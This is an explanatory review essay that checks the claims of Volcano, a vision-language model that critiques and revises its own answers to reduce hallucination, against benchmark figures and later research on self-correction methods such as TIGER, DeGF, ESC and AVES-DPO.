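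The comparison with LLaVA-RLHF is fairer because Lee and colleagues trained a second version of Volcano on the same base model, LLaVA-SFT+ 7B. This version hallucinated on 59% of questions (about 57), compared with 68% (about 65) for LLaVA-RLHF and 67% (about 64) for the base model. This is the best evidence that the method works on more than one base model, although it comes from the same 96 questions. It doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' claim that written feedback is a better training signal than a numerical reward, because Volcano also gets several attempts at each question, while LLaVA-RLHF gets one.

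The paper's introduction says that Volcano improves on these earlier methods by 24.9%, without showing the calculation. The figure appears to be an average of three relative gains in MMHal-Bench score:

- 36.8% over LURE (2.60 against 1.90)
- 31.3% over Woodpecker (2.60 against 1.98)
- 6.8% over LLaVA-RLHF, for the version with the same base model (2.19 against 2.05)

The mean improvement across the three comparisons is 24.99%, or 24.9% if truncated rather than rounded. If this reconstruction is right, the headline figure depends mainly on the two comparisons with different base models. It also measures average score, while the mean relative reduction in hallucination rate across the same three comparisons is 12.7%. Against LLaVA-1.5, Volcano's score rose by 7.4% at the smaller size and 3.9% at the larger.

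### General ability

A model could hallucinate less by becoming too cautious to be useful, so Lee and colleagues also tested Volcano on MMBench and MM-Vet, two benchmarks of general ability. They report that both sizes of the model improved on both benchmarks, but the MMBench gain they report for the smaller model is an error.

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) contains multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities. It repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives a model credit only if it is right every time. Lee and colleagues report 59.9 for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and 62.3 for Volcano. The 59.9 is the plain average of LLaVA-1.5's six category scores. Volcano's category scores average 58.4, so its 62.3 must be a different kind of total, probably one in which every question counts equally.

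Liu and colleagues' paper on LLaVA-1.5 gives that model an overall score of 64.3. Volcano therefore scores lower on either basis, with 58.4 against 59.9 or 62.3 against 64.3. Its largest loss was in reasoning about attributes, where the score fell from 73.1 to 65.2. The larger model improved from 67.7 to 69.4 overall, and the LLaVA-1.5 paper also gives 67.7 as the starting figure.

MM-Vet has 218 open-ended questions, many of which need several abilities, such as reading a price in a photograph and doing arithmetic with it. GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 1. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *MM-Vet* that GPT-4's marks varied between runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so they averaged five runs. Their reported totals typically varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The smaller Volcano model's gain of 0.8 points is barely larger than that, while the larger model's gain of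 1.9 points is harder to attribute to variation in the marking.

Lee and colleagues highlight that the larger model's maths score roughly doubled, from 7.7 to 15, but don't mention that the smaller model's halved, from 7.7 to 3.8. Maths scores of 3.8, 7.7 and 11.5 recur among the models tested on MM-Vet. These are 1/26, 2/26 and 3/26 as percentages, so the benchmark probably has 26 maths questions. The larger Volcano would then have earned about four marks and the smaller one about one, instead of two each.

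## Does self-criticism make the model look again, or repeat its mistake?

Lee and colleagues argue that writing feedback sends Volcano back to the picture, and their evidence is the model's attention. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. Whenever Volcano writes a token, each attention head (one of many small units working in parallel in every layer) gives a weight aⱼ to every earlier position j, including the 576 image vectors, and adds up what it finds there:

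output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where Σⱼ aⱼ = 1

The vector vⱼ holds the information the head takes from position j. A large weight on an image patch means the head draws heavily on that patch, but the effect on the answer also depends on vⱼ and on how later layers use the output.

### Attention to the image during feedback

Lee and colleagues read the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MMHal-Bench and noticed that its first answers often named the right objects but got their attributes or relations wrong, while the feedback described the picture more fully. The attention weights seemed consistent with this. On average, image patches received more attention, over a wider area, while the model wrote feedback than while it wrote the first answer. This happened even though the feedback prompt also contains the first answer, which takes a share of a fixed total of attention.

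To get one number per patch, they averaged the three largest weights across layers, then the three largest across heads, and then the l largest across the text's tokens, where l is the length of the shorter of the two texts. They also tried the minimum, maximum and plain mean, but chose this rule because it gave the clearest visualisation.

The last step favours the longer text. If the first answer has 10 tokens and the feedback has 50, the rule averages the weights of all 10 answer tokens but only the 10 strongest feedback tokens. Even if the weights for both texts came from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the answer would average 0.50 and the feedback 0.89. The rule also picks the strongest tokens separately for each patch, so a longer text makes attention look wider as well as stronger. Feedback on an answer like "red" is almost certainly longer than the answer. It would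 be fairer to compare the feedback with a plain description of the image cut to the same length.

The analysis also covers only the cases in which Volcano chose its revision. If attention was just as strong when the model wrote feedback that led to a bad revision, strong attention can't explain why some revisions succeed.

The silver pot example also complicates Lee and colleagues' account, because it shows that a model can attend to the right place and still get the answer wrong. When Volcano first answered "red", the colour of the berries, its attention was mostly on the outer part of the image, around the rim of the pot. During feedback, its attention spread over both the pot and the berries, and it focused on the matching areas when it wrote "silver" and "red", which does fit their account.

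### Attending to a region and using it

Later studies found the same thing on a larger scale. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention in several families of vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B, on questions where people had marked the part of the image containing the answer. The deeper layers gave the marked part more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) includes similar examples from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which attended to the relevant details of three-legged animals and altered car logos but still miscounted them.

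Zhou and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly on 138 of 197 normal pictures, but on 131 of those 138 it gave the same number for the edited version. Changing "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal" hardly helped; the model still repeated its answer in 120 of 132 cases. In about half of the cases where it gave the usual count, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states favoured the correct count at some middle layer. A second attempt could therefore often have drawn on information already in the model, but rewording the question rarely led the model to use it.

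To find out which patches matter, researchers have to intervene. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, corrupted an image, restored the internal vector for one patch, and measured how much of the model's original score came back:

Γ = (restored score − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score)

If a model relied mainly on the object in question, Γ should be highest for patches that overlap it. For LLaVA-1.5, the correlation between Γ and overlap was only about 0.05. This work is preliminary, and its measure of overlap makes the correlation hard to interpret. The measure divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch lying wholly inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One patch that the paper gives as an example of high influence with little overlap scores 0.049, so it may lie entirely within the box.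 Other influential patches had no overlap, which is better evidence that a model can depend on parts of the image away from the object.

Lee and colleagues did not run such a test. Someone could blank out the image patches that Volcano attends to when it writes "silver" and check whether it still writes the word.

Attention maps may be more useful for changing what the model receives. Liu and colleagues took the map from the layers that best matched the marked regions, used it to highlight the part of the picture the model attended to, and gave the model the altered picture with the same question. This improved accuracy across four model families without any training. The encoder produces new vectors from the altered picture, whereas Volcano writes its feedback from the original ones.

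### Models that review their own answers

Even when its feedback draws on the picture, a model still has to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Text-only models were poor at this when Volcano appeared. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options in these questions often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

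Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Its revisions fixed many wrong answers, but without the correct answers the model couldn't identify which of its answers to leave unchanged. In Volcano, the decision stage has to make that judgement, and without that stage the revisions made Volcano's performance worse.

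Huang and colleagues also compared methods that used the same number of responses. On mathematics problems, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated over nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Lee and colleagues compared Volcano, which makes between four and ten calls per question, with a single answer from LLaVA-1.5. A stricter test would compare Volcano with LLaVA-1.5 when LLaVA-1.5 also writes several answers and chooses among them.

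These results don't transfer directly to Volcano. Huang and colleagues used models with no special training in criticism, and a mathematics problem has no picture to check.

In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with images. They asked a model to label one region of a crowded scene. In one condition, they told the model to "carefully review and refine" its answer, for three rounds. In another, the same model answered yes or no to whether its label fitted the object, which was either cropped from the image or marked on it. If it said no, it tried again, for up to five rounds (three for GPT-4V). In a third condition, the researchers told the model whether it was right. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on 100 images from the ADE20k dataset.

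| Model | First answer | After reviewing its answer | With yes/no verification | When told if it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA 13B | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

On the first dataset, every model did worse after reviewing its answer. GPT-4V lost 17.41 points, and the largest loss among the open models was 10.18. Verification helped every model, though ViP-LLaVA barely gained. On a second dataset, COCO, the largest gain from verification was 4.46 points, for GPT-4V. CogVLM was the only model that improved there by reviewing its answer, gaining about a point.

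LLaVA-1.5 13B is the base of the larger Volcano, so its results are especially relevant. When Liao and colleagues gave it the correct label as feedback, its accuracy rose to 94.8%, so it could follow good feedback but lacked a reliable critic. The yes-or-no check was better but still weak. The model's F1 score for spotting wrong labels was 51.1 when it reviewed its answer, compared with 56.2 for the yes-or-no check with a mark on the full image and 61.7 with a crop.

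Like this check, Volcano's decision stage replaces an open request to improve an answer with a narrow choice. But cropping also lets the encoder use all its patches on one object. That seems to matter, since about half of the improvement in F1 came from using a crop instead of a mark. Volcano compares two complete answers without a closer view of any part of the image, and an ordinary question doesn't come with a marked region to crop.

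### A critic that has read the wrong answer

Volcano's critic receives the first answer along with the image. Zhao, Yu and colleagues argue in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) that this is a mistake, because an invented detail in the answer can influence how the model interprets the image, and the critic may then endorse the detail.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a newer model, on 1,000 photographs from COCO. They measured hallucination with CHAIRₛ, the share of captions that name at least one object not among those people labelled in the photograph. A plain loop of feedback and revision raised it from 0.070 to 0.080, or about ten more captions in a thousand. The original model's score varied by 0.008 between random seeds, so this is weak evidence that feedback increases hallucination. The loop more clearly worsened the captions as a whole, since BERTScore, which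 measures how close a text is in meaning to human-written captions, fell from 0.588 to 0.528.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They chose photographs that showed one thing but not another that often appears with it, such as a kitchen without a knife. The plain feedback mentioned the absent object in 5.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for their method, TIGER. But they counted any mention of the word, so a correct "there is no knife" counts the same as a mention that wrongly implies there is one. Reading the 50 or so cases would show how often the feedback repeated a mistake.

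TIGER keeps the answer away from the first reading of the image. The model lists facts from the image in one call and facts from its answer in another, and a separate program compares the lists. Each claim f gets a risk score:

r(f) = (1 − s(f)) + λc(f)

Here s is how well the image facts support the claim, c is how strongly they contradict it, and λ is the weight on c. The model then rewrites only the riskiest claims. Separating the two lists brought CHAIRₛ back to its original level of 0.070, and adding the risk scores lowered it to 0.050. Hiding the answer from the critic therefore seems to have kept hallucination from rising without lowering it by itself.

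### The Volcano-style run

Zhao and colleagues also ran a loop that they label Volcano, and its results are better than their argument implies. It lowered CHAIRₛ from 0.060 to 0.040 on LLaVA-1.5 7B and left it at 0.070 on Qwen2.5-Omni. They also used AMBER, a benchmark that combines image descriptions with yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the questions fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, which is within the variation between seeds.

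Zhao and colleagues prompted the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen models for criticism and revision instead of using a trained Volcano model, so this was not a test of Volcano itself. They also left out the decision stage, so every revision replaced the answer before it. Their formula for the revision step includes the answer and the feedback but omits the image, although the prompt they print has a place for one. If the image was missing, the model had to rely on the feedback for any further information about it. They describe the prompts as verbatim copies from Volcano's repository, but the wording differs from that of the prompts Lee and colleagues published.

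An untrained LLaVA-1.5 reduced invented objects by criticising its own captions, even without a step to reject bad revisions. On MMHal-Bench, the trained Volcano did worse under the same condition. The difference may come from the task. The caption metric, CHAIR, doesn't penalise omissions, so a caption's score improves when the model drops a doubtful object. But a question about the colour of a pot needs a specific answer, and a revision that changes it can easily be wrong.

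CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how researchers collect the captions. Lim and colleagues found an invented object in 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions, while Zhao and colleagues found one in 6%. Zhao's team capped captions at 128 tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

### Other ways to correct an answer

DeGF, a method from 2025, replaces written criticism with a picture. An image generator draws the scene that the first answer describes, and the model then answers again while comparing the real picture with the drawn one. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token from both pictures, and combines them:

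new score = real score + α(real score − drawn score)

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with α set to 0.5. If the first answer invented a knife, the drawing will probably contain one, so "knife" scores higher with the drawing than with the photograph, and the formula lowers its score. "Plate" scores about the same with both and hardly changes. The wrong answer still influences the second attempt, but through the drawing's scores, which the formula subtracts.

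In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a faster image generator than the original, DeGF lowered CHAIRₛ on Qwen2.5-Omni from 0.070 to 0.060. But it also lowered accuracy on AMBER's questions, from 77.0% to 68.3% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 70.3% to 65.7% on LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy may have fallen because an answer of "yes" gives an image generator almost nothing to draw.

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second vision-language model to decide whether the first answer needs revision and later to choose between the old and new answers. The revising model receives the image, the question and an emotional prompt that encourages more care, but not its first answer or a description of the error. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points, about as much as Volcano's did. A written criticism may therefore be unnecessary for a gain of that size, although a second model may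 simply be a better judge.

Assuming equal numbers of present and absent objects, the accuracy and F1 scores in *ESC* imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly confirmed 11.4% of absent objects on the adversarial split before correction and 13.1% after it. This false-positive rate also rose on the popular split, from 6.4% to 7.5%, and slightly on the random split. Volcano also shifted towards saying "yes", possibly because of its extra training. Nguyen and colleagues did no training, so a correction loop can evidently produce this shift without it.

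AVES-DPO, the method that Lim and colleagues developed, moves self-correction from answer time to training. Two object detectors check which objects in a LLaVA-1.5 description are really there, and two larger vision-language models check doubtful objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrites its description using their findings. Each pair of descriptions becomes a training example, and the model learns to prefer the corrected version y⁺ to the original y⁻ by minimising

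−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β controls the strength of the preference. Volcano learned from another model's mistakes, while these pairs contain the model's own. Lim and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write the corrections because it found GPT-4V's versions much less probable than its own, which they expected to make learning harder.

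After training on 5,200 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model invented objects in 12.2% of its descriptions, down from 51.4%. Some of that drop came from saying less, since the share of real objects it mentioned on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. But its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, which shorter descriptions can't explain. The model writes its own corrections, but other models find the errors, so this method is much closer to the outside help that worked for Huang and colleagues than to Volcano's loop.
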